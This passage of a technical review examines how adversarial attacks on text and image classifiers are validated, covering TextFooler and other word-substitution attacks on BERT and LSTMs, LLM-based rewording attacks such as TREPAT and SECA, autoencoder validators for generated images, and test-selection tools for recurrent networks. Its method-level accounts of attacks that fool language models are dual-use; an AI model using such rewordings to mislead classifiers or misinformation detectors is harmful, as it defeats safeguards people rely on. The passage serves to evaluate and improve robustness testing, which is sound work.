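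A substitution can pass the automatic checks and still change a sentence's meaning. In the review "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", TextFooler replaced "hardly" with "just", and BERT's prediction changed from negative, with 84% confidence, to positive, with nearly 100%. The replacement must have passed the limits on embedding distance and sentence similarity, since TextFooler discards candidates that fail them. Both words are adverbs, and the new sentence is grammatical. The change affects one word in eight, or 12.5%, which is within the 20% that the genetic attack allows.

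But replacing "hardly memorable" with "just memorable" removes the claim that the film is easy to forget. "Ho-hum" is still mildly critical, so readers might disagree about the label, and BERT's answer is no longer clearly wrong. Counter-fitting probably did not help because it separates only listed antonyms, and "hardly" and "just" are not antonyms in the usual sense.

Sentence similarity is a weak safeguard against changes in meaning. If an encoder averaged the word vectors of an eight-word sentence, and those vectors were unrelated and of equal length, replacing one word with an unrelated one would still leave a similarity of 7/8, or 0.875. The minimum similarity in attacks is often about 0.85 or lower, so even an unrelated word would pass.

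Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that real encoders behave in a similar way, though they are more sophisticated. They took news articles that TextFooler had altered and put different kinds of words in the positions it had changed. Replacing up to ten words with random common ones still left an average similarity of roughly 0.80 or more, and antonyms scored about as high as synonyms.

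The candidate lists contained few suitable synonyms to begin with. Of the 30 nearest neighbours in the adjusted embeddings, on average only 0.22 were synonyms in the sense the sentence needed, about one was a synonym in some other sense, and 27 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word. A dictionary can also suggest synonyms in the wrong sense. WordNet, a lexical database, lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but "I highly urge it" is not praise for a film. In 4,140 texts altered by PWWS, an attack that uses WordNet, three quarters of the replacements had the wrong sense.

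These figures make the attacks look somewhat worse than they are, because Chiang and Lee count a replacement as correct only if WordNet lists it. A word with the wrong sense also need not change an article's correct label. The articles were about world news, sport, business or technology, and one odd verb rarely changes an article's topic.

### Thresholds set by readers

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues, unlike Chiang and Lee, asked people to judge the altered texts, and used the answers to choose stricter limits. They ran the genetic attack on an LSTM and TextFooler on BERT. For each combination of attack and data set, ten people rated each of 100 altered texts on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

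Readers' ratings depend on how the question is worded. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meaning differs. The volunteers in the 2018 study had rated similarity. When asked about meaning instead, readers gave the genetic attack an average of 2.70 and TextFooler 3.28, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had set.

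The low rating is consistent with 92.3% of answers matching the original label, because a review can lose much of its detail and still be clearly negative. The genetic attack may therefore preserve labels fairly well without preserving meaning, and a test of a sentiment classifier only needs the label to stay the same.

LanguageTool found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's samples, 32% of the genetic attack's, and 38% overall. Some were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick" for "a grating, emaciated flick". Readers who were shown one sentence at a time and asked whether a computer had altered it were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

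Morris and colleagues then raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed, on average, that the substitutions preserved the meaning. They needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between words and 0.98 between sentences, and they used a different encoder to measure the sentence similarity. They also rejected any replacement that introduced an error according to LanguageTool.

| Reviews | Rating for meaning, original limits | Stricter limits | Attack success, original limits | Stricter limits |
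|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's apparent success therefore depended on loose limits. The limit on word similarity mattered most: removing it raised the success rate on film-review sentences from 10.6% back to 52.9%. Removing only the limit on sentence similarity raised it to 28.7%, and removing only the grammar check raised it to 11.6%.

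Loose limits had also distorted comparisons between attacks. Jin and colleagues had reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for the genetic attack. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches TextFooler's limits, the genetic search succeeded more often (95.0% against 91.1%), but it needed about 3,200 queries per text, compared with 77 for TextFooler.

The remaining success rate of about 10% may understate how often BERT fails on faithful rewordings. Chiang and Lee found that embedding similarity barely separates synonyms with the right sense from those with the wrong one, so a high threshold discards many good replacements as well as bad ones. A high threshold is also more likely to keep other forms of the same word. In one surviving sample, BERT switched from negative to positive when "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" became "Skip the films…", which is a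 real but narrow kind of failure.

Morris and colleagues also report that the stricter attack introduced no grammatical errors. They used LanguageTool both to filter the substitutions and to count the errors, so this result was almost guaranteed. LanguageTool misses many errors. When Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into sentences, it found an average of only 0.97 errors.

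### What 378 readers noticed

The largest study of readers, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), covers nine attacks. Its 378 participants read reviews of up to 50 words. Each person first saw five altered and five original texts, one at a time and in mixed order. They labelled the sentiment of each text and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. Later they saw more altered texts and had to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were.

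| Attack | Readers gave the original label | Judged computer-altered | Changed words found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original text) | 88.8% | 21.4% | – |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 57.8% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 65.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 54.7% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 46.3% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 63.7% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 44.3% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 54.7% |
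| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 45.3% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 39.4% |
| All attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 52.4% |

FGA is a faster version of the 2018 genetic attack. The difference from original text was not statistically significant for FGA and the three attacks above it in the table.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of the altered texts in a different class. But readers also disagreed with the official label on 11% of the original reviews, so the attacks account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points.

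CLARE's changes were the hardest to find, but CLARE was also one of the two worst attacks at preserving the label. Like BAE and BERT-Attack, it uses a masked language model, which predicts words from their context. Both "superb" and "dreadful" fit in "the acting was ___", so a replacement can read naturally and still reverse the sentiment. By contrast, readers found more than half of IGA's changes but nearly always gave the original label. A tester who selected samples by how hard the changes were to find would therefore choose some of those least likely to keep their label.

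Readers missed nearly half of the changed words, but the 52.4% they found is much better than chance. The altered texts had up to 40% of their words changed, and for most attacks the proportion was spread evenly over that range, so picking words at random would find roughly a fifth of the changed words.

Readers found texts with more changed words more suspicious and less clear, but the number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether they gave the original label. Limiting the number of edits is therefore a poor way to preserve the label, at least on short reviews, since one badly chosen word can change it. Readers also reported new grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, whereas LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%.

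All the texts in this study came from attacks on DistilBERT, a small transformer, so none of the results come directly from a recurrent network:

| Study | Model attacked | What readers judged |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot and colleagues | LSTM | Label, similarity |
| Jin and colleagues | LSTM for film reviews, BERT for sentence pairs | Label, meaning, grammar |
| Morris and colleagues | LSTM for the genetic attack, BERT for TextFooler | Meaning; suspicion for TextFooler only |
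| Dyrmishi and colleagues | DistilBERT | Label, meaning, grammar, suspicion, changed words |
| Huang and colleagues (*AEON*) | BERT | Label, meaning, naturalness |

Someone testing an LSTM cannot rely on samples made for a transformer. Jin and colleagues gave their LSTM long film reviews that had fooled BERT, and it still classified 85.1% of them correctly. The tester has to generate new samples, and their quality may differ. An LSTM usually misclassifies a text after fewer changes than BERT does, which might make its samples more faithful to the originals, but nobody has compared the two with the same readers and limits. Morris and colleagues did not run their stricter attack on an LSTM.

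### Language models as writers

Word-by-word attacks often fail to preserve meaning because they choose each replacement from a list, whereas a language model can rephrase a whole passage. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to use a language model. It still replaced single words but had the model choose the synonyms.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) presents TREPAT, a method that splits a text into fragments and has a language model rephrase each one. A full rephrasing usually changes more than necessary, so TREPAT breaks it into separate edits. For example, it obtained three edits from "The recent rise of food prices is resulting in widespread discontent": "rise of" became "surge in", "is resulting in" became "has caused",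 and "discontent" became "unease". It then tries the edits in combination, continuing from the five versions that have lowered the classifier's confidence most, until the label changes or it has used 50 queries.

TREPAT was tested against four classifiers, including a bidirectional LSTM. Two linguists compared 350 of its samples with samples from the best competing attack, without knowing which was which. When they had a preference, they judged TREPAT's version closer in meaning to the original 64% to 75% of the time, depending on the task. The results for naturalness were mixed, and for fact-checking claims the linguists preferred the competitor's version 60% of the time.

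The linguists judged which of two versions was better, not whether either was good enough, so the study does not measure how often the substitutions preserved the label. Even this comparison was hard. When both linguists judged the same pair and made a clear choice, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) measures how often the faults reported by metamorphic testing are real. This method changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, such as none at all, and reports a fault if the effect is different. People checked a sample of the reported faults and found that 62% were real. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input, which is also a problem with synonym attacks.

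### Language models as judges

Filtering with *AEON*, the oldest automatic method for judging text mutants in these studies, lowered the share of false alarms among reported failures from 44% to 26%. The attacks produced 3,262 reported failures, of which about 1,827 seem to have been real errors. Huang and colleagues state that only 1,435 of their 8,000 test cases revealed real errors, but that number is 44% of the reported failures, so it seems to be their estimate of the false alarms.

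More recent work has large language models decide whether two texts mean the same. *SECA* (2025), which rewords questions to make chatbots state falsehoods, compared its judge with two people. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The judge agreed with the first person on 86.5% of cases. Chance alone would have produced about 49%, so kappa is (0.865 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.74. Kappa with the second person was 0.63. *SECA* describes this as reasonably strong agreement, but every disagreement was over a rewording that the judge accepted and the person rejected. Of the rewordings the judge accepted, the first person approved 77% and the second 68%, so 23% to 32% of the rewordings a tester keeps might not be faithful.

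People also disagree with one another, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two annotators judged whether the meaning was the same in 150 examples, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.63. The automatic judge's kappa was 0.68 with one annotator and 0.64 with the other. By this measure it was about as good as a second person, though two annotators are too few to show how much people in general differ.

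*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a more formal standard for deciding when a language model can replace human annotators. The test leaves out each annotator in turn and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the person left out. If it does for at least half of the annotators, the replacement is justified. A tester could apply this to a few dozen mutants before using the model to judge thousands.

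*Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) uses a strict judge based on natural language inference, which predicts whether one text follows from another. People approved 94.7% of the mutants the judge accepted. It also rejected some good ones, but that is a sensible trade-off for a tester, who can always generate more. However, the remaining 5.3% of accepted mutants could still make up a large share of the reported failures, as with DeepStellar's spoiled digits.

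The judge also overestimated the quality of mutants made by simple rules, but its judgements of those written by a language model were close to people's. Its accuracy on one generator's output may therefore not hold for another's, so a tester who switches from rephrasing to synonym substitution should have people check a new sample.

The judge should also be independent of the attack. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one language model writes adversarial text and another scores its similarity to the original from 1 to 10. The attack uses the score to help guide its next attempt and accepts only text above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps the text closer to the original but makes the attack succeed less often. Like the speech-quality predictors that Schwarzer and colleagues tried, this score is not an independent check because it guides the search, so people or a separate judge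 should make the final check.

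## Image tests: automatic validators compared with human judgement

People can check a picture of a digit more quickly than a rewritten review, because they can usually name the digit at a glance. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) had 220 people check images that a classifier had got wrong, and compared their answers with those of two automatic validators. They asked separately whether each image was valid and whether it had kept its seed's label. Neither the DeepStellar team nor the testRNN team had asked people these questions.

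### Five generators and three sets of images

Riccio and Tonella tested five tools, each of which alters or generates images until the classifier's answer differs from the expected label:

- **DeepXplore** and **DLFuzz** change pixels directly. DeepXplore adds patches or changes the brightness of the whole image, while DLFuzz adds slight noise.
- **Sinvad** and **Feature Perturbations** use a generative network, which turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. Sinvad changes the latent vector. Feature Perturbations, the tool of Dunn and colleagues, changes the output of the network's first layers.
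- **DeepJanus** converts a digit into an outline with control points and moves the points.

The images were handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and photographs of everyday objects (ImageNet). Each tool produced 100 failures for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. All the tools except DeepJanus, which could not handle ImageNet, also produced 20 failures for ImageNet. To save computing time, Riccio and Tonella used only one class from each set, the digit 5 for MNIST and SVHN and pizza for ImageNet.

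Two people judged each image. For digits, they chose a number from 0 to 9 or said the image showed no digit. An image counted as valid if both people gave it a label from the task and invalid if both rejected it. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed. The last two columns are for the automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle.

| Images | Generator | Valid, according to people | Valid images that kept the label | Accepted by DAIV | Accepted by SelfOracle |
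|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 35% | 35% |
| Handwritten digits | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 37% | 85% |
| Handwritten digits | Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 97% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 90% | 100% |
| Handwritten digits | DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 51% | 99% |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
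| House numbers | Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| House numbers | DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| ImageNet | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Sinvad | 60% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | Feature Perturbations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People recognised nearly all the handwritten digits as digits, but a little under half of those from the two generative tools no longer looked like a 5. For house numbers, an average of only 38% of the valid images kept their label.

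The house-number results are less certain than the others. The two assessors disagreed on 134 of the 500 images, presumably the hardest to read. If those counted as invalid, the share of valid images would fall from 81% to 59%. Some photographs also include neighbouring digits, and Riccio and Tonella don't report how people label the unaltered photographs. Some of the changed labels may therefore be due to the original photographs. That could explain why DLFuzz's slight noise seems to have changed half of the labels here but only 1% of those for handwritten digits.

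### How an autoencoder judges an image

Both validators use an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to hold every detail, so the networks have to learn the regularities of their training images. They then rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly.

Suppose images have only two pixels, which are equal in ordinary images. The encoder can store their average, and the decoder can use it for both pixels. The image (0.8, 0.8) comes back unchanged. The image (0.9, 0.3) comes back as (0.6, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. A validator with a threshold of 0.05 would accept the first image and reject the second.

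SelfOracle uses this rebuilding error. DAIV, which Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) introduced in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, uses a likelihood instead. Its decoder gives an expected value μ and a spread σ for each pixel. If the values follow a bell curve, the log-likelihood of image x is

ln p(x) = −Σᵢ [(xᵢ − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + ln σᵢ] + constant

A pixel that hardly varies in the training data gets a small σ, so even a slight deviation there greatly lowers the image's likelihood. The background of an MNIST digit is always black. If σ is 0.01 for a background pixel, brightening it by 0.05 divides the likelihood by about 270,000. This may be why DAIV rejected so many of DLFuzz's slightly noisy digits.

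### Choosing the threshold

The tester chooses SelfOracle's false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary images it rejects by mistake. The tool fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images and sets its threshold so that this share of the distribution lies above it. A rate of 1% would reject about 600 of MNIST's 60,000 training digits, while the 0.01% that Riccio and Tonella used would reject about six. The threshold is based only on ordinary images, so this method doesn't measure how many spoiled ones will pass.

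DAIV also needs a set of images that are certainly invalid. For handwritten digits, Dola and colleagues used pictures of clothing. They tried a range of thresholds and kept the one with the highest F-measure, which balances two kinds of error:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The chosen threshold worked very well on these images, with 0.3% false positives and 1.42% false negatives. But testers need to tell readable digits from spoiled ones, which is much harder than telling a digit from a shirt.

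Dola and colleagues applied DAIV to the output of three test generators, including DeepXplore and DLFuzz, and concluded that 42% of the tests were invalid on average. They did not check this result against human judgement. In Riccio and Tonella's study, DAIV rejected 59 of 99 handwritten digits from DLFuzz, but people recognised all 59, so the 42% is probably too high.

Dola and colleagues also added DAIV's likelihood to DeepXplore's search goal, which produced 5.6 times as many valid handwritten digits. They used DAIV both to guide the search and to check the results, so the increase is not independent evidence that the digits were easier for people to read.

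### How a clean 9 passes as a valid 4

In the two-pixel example, suppose images brighter than 0.5 belong to class A and darker ones to class B. Darkening an image from (0.8, 0.8) to (0.3, 0.3) changes its class, but the autoencoder still reconstructs the new image perfectly.

The same can happen to a handwritten 4 with an open top. If a tool joins the two upper strokes, the result may be a clean 9. The training data contain thousands of 9s, so the rebuilding error is low and the validator accepts the image. If the classifier then labels it 9, the testing tool records a false failure, as it would for DeepStellar's rotated 6. The validator cannot prevent this because it uses neither the seed nor the label.

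The effect can be large, as it was for Sinvad's images of house numbers. Both validators accepted all 100 images. People agreed that 67 were valid, but only about six of those still showed a 5. A tester who relied on either validator would therefore have reported 100 failures, when people had confirmed only about six.

A second classifier could check the label automatically, but it might make the same mistakes as the one under test.

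### Where validators and people disagreed

Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time and call this a good match. That figure is less impressive given how few images were invalid. People agreed on 914 images and judged 819 of them valid, so a validator that accepted everything would have been right 90% of the time. On the same images, DAIV was right 70% of the time and SelfOracle 81%.

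Both validators missed most of the 95 images that people considered invalid. DAIV rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus. SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images in that set, including 46 that people could read. It rejected none of the 65 invalid images outside that set.

Most of the disagreements had one of three causes:

- **An unfamiliar background.** DeepXplore often made the black background of a handwritten digit lighter. Of the 75 digits that people recognised, DAIV rejected 65 and SelfOracle 60. Both accepted all 18 that people could not recognise. Some of these may have been almost entirely black, which an autoencoder can easily rebuild.
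- **An unfamiliar style.** DeepJanus turned colour photographs of house numbers into black-and-white outlines. Many were still readable, but they looked nothing like the training data.
- **Very varied training data.** An autoencoder trained on ImageNet learns so many textures and edges that it can rebuild almost anything. Both validators accepted every ImageNet test, including several from Sinvad that people saw as a meaningless patchwork.

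One table in the published results gives SelfOracle's acceptance rate for DLFuzz's handwritten digits as 85%, but the counts in another imply at least 99%.

### Why better models may produce more invalid failures

A search for failures alters an image of a digit until the classifier gets it wrong. A weak classifier may fail while the digit is still clear, but an accurate one usually classifies clear digits correctly, so the search often has to continue until people also find the digit hard to read.

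*Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020), an earlier study of DeepJanus, trained the same network twice with different learning rates, giving accuracies of 99.11% and 84.34%. People looked at 90 failures from each version and misread 21 from the accurate version and 8 from the weak one. Among the digits they read correctly, their average confidence was 0.46 for the accurate version and 1.52 for the weak one, on a scale from −2 to 2.

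The study calls the misread images invalid, but people had to choose a digit from 0 to 9, so some may have been clear examples of another digit. Only one person judged each image. The result also comes from a single pair of digit classifiers, although tests on a simulated self-driving car showed the same pattern. The better version of the car failed on 142 roads, of which only 1 met official design guidelines, while the weaker version failed on 229, of which 56 did.

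The earlier example of DeepStellar's spoiled digits shows that a stronger model can also have a larger share of false failures even when the search does not adapt to the model. With 200 spoiled images among 10,000 mutants, about half of the recorded failures were false when the network misclassified 2% of the rest. The false share would be about 17% for a weak model that misclassifies 10% of the rest, and about 80% for a strong one that misclassifies 0.5%. Unchecked failure counts therefore make the difference between the two models look smaller than it is.

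### The benchmark of generative models

The two generative tools in the 2022 study are hard to compare because they used different networks and search methods. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compares three kinds of generator within the same genetic search. The first is a variational autoencoder (VAE), the kind of network that the validators use. The second is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce images that a second network mistakes for real ones. The third is a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it step by step.

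For each task, the team made 100 seeds per generator and kept those that the classifier labelled correctly. The search then altered the latent vectors for up to 250 rounds, stopping at the first failure. The team left out automatic validators because they ignore label preservation, and had 364 people judge the failures instead, two per image. With the larger of two step sizes, these are the failures that people confirmed as both valid and label-preserving:

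| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Diffusion did best on photographs of objects and worst on digits, perhaps because the team adapted a model trained on colour pictures. The paper gives 92.86% as the best label preservation, for diffusion on pizza images with the smaller step, where 65 of 70 valid images kept their label. A VAE reached 100% on handwritten digits, but with only two valid images.

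Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps speed up the search without harming validity or label preservation, but with diffusion on house numbers, the larger step raised the number of failures from 66 to 95 and cut the number confirmed from 15 to 4. They also report that diffusion preserved up to 32 times as many labels as GANs on CIFAR-10, but their counts are 37 and 5, a ratio of about seven.

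### Work from 2025 and 2026

Newer tools still show a gap between automatic and human validation. *XMutant* (Chen, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) uses a heatmap to find the parts of a digit that matter most to the classifier, then alters them. SelfOracle accepted about 95% of the resulting failures. Ten people judged about 90% valid, but only about 70% kept their label.

A promising approach is to compare each mutant with its original. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) combine 13 measures of the difference between two images, including an autoencoder's error. A small classifier uses these measures to predict whether each pair is valid. A person labels some of the pairs on which the classifier is not confident, and it is retrained on those labels. In one of their two data sets, a pair counted as valid only if people gave both images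 the same label, "car" or "not car". On that data set, the validator was trained to predict whether a mutant keeps its original's label, which DAIV and SelfOracle cannot do.

The method still needs a lot of human labelling. To reach 96% accuracy, people had to label 19.5% of the images in an industrial data set and 48.8% in the car data set. The 96% includes these human labels, all counted as correct, so the program misjudged about 5% of the remaining industrial images and 8% of the remaining car images.

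Other researchers try to generate better images in the first place. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, move a GAN's latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 changes nothing, while smaller values regularise more strongly and give more typical images. For handwritten digits, people approved 11 of 25 tests at ψ = 1, 20 at ψ = 0.6 and 17 at ψ = 0.5. A measure of diversity fell by about a fifth between ψ = 1 and ψ = 0.6. With only 25 tests per setting, the best value of ψ is uncertain.

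*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) presents HyNeA, which uses the classifier's gradients to steer a diffusion model. On ImageNet, 20 people judged that 79% of HyNeA's images kept their label, compared with 29% for an earlier GAN tool and 46% for the diffusion generator from the 2024 benchmark. The 46% figure is based on only four images, two of pizza and two of teddy bears. Agreement among the raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34.

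### Which results apply to recurrent networks

Riccio and Tonella tested convolutional networks, as did Maryam and colleagues. These networks detect patterns in small patches of an image, whereas the recurrent networks in the DeepStellar and testRNN experiments process an image of a digit row by row.

Whether an image shows a readable 5 does not depend on the classifier, so a tester can reuse images that people have already labelled, along with their labels, to test an LSTM. The validators' weaknesses also carry over, because DAIV and SelfOracle check an image without using the classifier's output. For example, they will accept a clean 9 made from a 4 whichever network is under test.

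The percentages may not apply to an LSTM, because they describe images that a search selected for fooling a particular convolutional network. An LSTM may fail on different images. For example, it might be more sensitive to changes in the last few rows, because its forget gate has had fewer steps to weaken their influence. A search would then alter those rows more often, and changes there could preserve the label more or less often than elsewhere.

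Whether a mutated image keeps its label also depends on the kind of mutation. DLFuzz's results suggest that slight noise on handwritten digits usually preserves the label, which is some evidence that testRNN's mutations do too, if its noise is equally faint. None of the five generators uses DeepStellar's mix of rotation, scaling and other transformations, so how often that mix preserves labels is unknown. The digit networks tested with testRNN and DeepStellar were more than 98% accurate, so many of the recorded failures could be false.

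## DeepState and later tools: selecting samples for labelling and retraining

DeepStellar's state-guided search turned 100 digit images into 87,596 recorded failures in six hours. Labelling them all at ten seconds per image would take one person 243 hours, much of it spent on near-copies, since there are almost 900 failures per seed on average. User data cause a similar problem. Tonella (2022) observes that a widely used system collects more inputs than its developers can process, so they need a way to find the small share that exposes faults.

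Which inputs to label depends on the purpose. A 2025 survey by Guo and colleagues distinguishes between moving likely failures to the front of the labelling queue and choosing a subset to label and retrain on. Estimating accuracy is a third purpose, and a sample chosen to find failures makes accuracy look too low. If a network misclassifies 5% of its inputs and a selection method finds 100 failures in 200 labelled inputs, accuracy on those 200 is 50%, although the true figure is 95%. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which re-tests selection methods on language models for code, therefore evaluates accuracy estimation and failure discovery separately, with 200 inputs for each.

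### Inputs on which the prediction wavers

DeepState, a selection tool for recurrent networks that Liu, Feng and colleagues presented in 2022, uses changes in the network's state during a sequence to identify inputs it has probably misclassified. One way to make such changes visible is to apply the output layer after every word, which gives the label the network would choose if the text ended there. Suppose two six-word reviews produce these labels:

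- **Steady:** positive, positive, positive, positive, positive, positive
- **Wavering:** positive, negative, positive, negative, negative, positive

Both reviews end with the same predicted label. The prediction stays the same throughout the first review but changes at four of five opportunities in the second, which scores 0.8. A simple selection rule would have a person label the second review first. The rule could also skip inputs whose pattern of changes is already in the selection, to avoid labelling fifty mutants whose predictions change at the same words.

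In experiments on images and text with several recurrent models, DeepState was better than coverage-based methods at selecting misclassified inputs, and the selected data improved the models' robustness. However, coverage is a fairly weak baseline because it selects for variety rather than errors. Selection based on the network's confidence in its final label would be a stronger baseline.

Ranking inputs by wavering also misses some defects. A network that ignores "not" may stay positive throughout "I do not recommend this lovely-looking film", so the rule would rank this error last. A good network, however, should waver on a review that criticises the acting and then praises the ending.

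DeepVec, a 2025 method by Jiang, Yan and colleagues, uses the length and direction of the network's output vector at each step. A short vector often indicates an uncertain prediction. For example, if the scores for two classes differ by 4, the preferred class has a probability of 98%. Halving the vector's length without changing its direction reduces the difference to 2 and the probability to 88%, assuming the output layer has no offset. DeepVec judges whether two inputs put the network through similar states by comparing how the vector's direction changes over time.

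Length is only a rough guide, because a long vector can point in a direction that favours neither class. DeepVec still outperformed its competitors on average, although they were stronger than those DeepState faced and included uncertainty-based methods. On five datasets and three recurrent models, its average advantage in selecting failures ranged from 12.5% to 118.22%. These figures are relative, so if a competitor finds 20 failures, an advantage of 118% means DeepVec finds about 44. DeepVec needs only one run of the network per input, and it selected samples in between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the competitors' time.

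### Marble: how much depends on one word

An input can also deserve attention because a small change would alter the network's answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Marble*, estimate this for each word. They are the team behind DeepStellar. Their measure of robustness at word xᵢ is

robustness = Σ μ(xᵢ, x′), summed over every replacement x′ that leaves the output unchanged

where μ is the probability of choosing that replacement. In their example, the network is reading "I really like that movie", and "that" can become "the", "that" or "this" with equal probability. Only "the" changes the output, so the robustness is 2/3.

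The original word counts as one of its own replacements, which raises the score. A word with no synonyms would score 1 no matter how fragile the network is.

Testing every replacement for every new input would be slow, so Marble computes results in advance. It runs the network on the training data, tries replacements at each step, groups similar words and hidden states, and stores the average result for each group. For a new input, it looks up the group that matches each word and hidden state.

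The average is misleading if a group mixes robust and fragile states. Suppose three states in one group output "positive" with probabilities 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 with replacements. The stored average is 5/9. The squared error, summed over both labels and averaged over the states, is 4/81, or about 0.049. If the permitted error is 0.037, Marble separates the third state from the other two and trains a small classifier to draw the boundary between them. It repeats this until every group's error is within the limit.

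The published limits on average squared error cannot be on the scale the algorithm defines. With two labels, this error never exceeds 0.5, so a limit of 0.6 or 1.0 should cause no splitting. Yet the reported experiments on two-label tasks went through 19 to 30 rounds of refinement with those limits.

Du and colleagues had no true robustness values to compare with Marble's estimates, so they checked its ranking of words by attacking the network. They replaced the word with the lowest estimate with a random synonym and counted how often the final label changed. They did the same for the word with the highest estimate and for a randomly chosen word.

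| Inputs | Least robust word | Random word | Most robust word |
|---|---|---|---|
| News titles | 20.1% | 11.7% | 4.2% |
| Online comments | 9.4% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Film reviews | 3.8% | 1.7% | 1.1% |

The estimates give the right order on all three tasks. This is encouraging because they measure the effect on the output immediately after the changed word, while the attack succeeds only if the final label changes. In a 256-word film review, the effect of an early change can fade before the end.

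Part of the difference could come from the synonym lists, though. If many of the "most robust" words have few or no synonyms, replacing them will rarely change anything. Ranking words by their number of synonyms would have been a useful comparison.

An older method, POPQORN, calculates a guaranteed bound on the perturbation a recurrent network can withstand. It took an average of 52.8 minutes per news title, compared with 0.03 seconds for Marble, and finished only 42 titles. Attacks on the words it rated least robust succeeded 14.9% of the time, compared with 20.1% for Marble. That gap is equivalent to about two titles in 42, so the difference in speed is much better established than the difference in success rate. Marble provides no guarantee, and its time excludes building its model.

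Marble's stored model is also incomplete. It lacked an average of 39.9% of the transitions in the test data for news titles and 21.3% for film reviews. The paper does not explain how Marble scores these missing transitions.

Each replacement is a word whose ordinary embedding has a cosine similarity above 0.75 with that of the original word. Du and colleagues call this conservative, but such embeddings can place opposites close together, and nobody checked whether the replacements kept the label. A low score may therefore mean that the network responded correctly to a change in meaning. A high score doesn't mean that the answer is right, since a network can be consistently wrong.

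### DeepCover: predicting errors from the final state

*DeepCover* tries to predict errors directly. It groups hidden states by k-means clustering, which assigns each one to the nearest cluster centre, and treats each cluster as one state of a simpler machine. Unlike DeepStellar's grid, the clusters follow the distribution of the hidden states.

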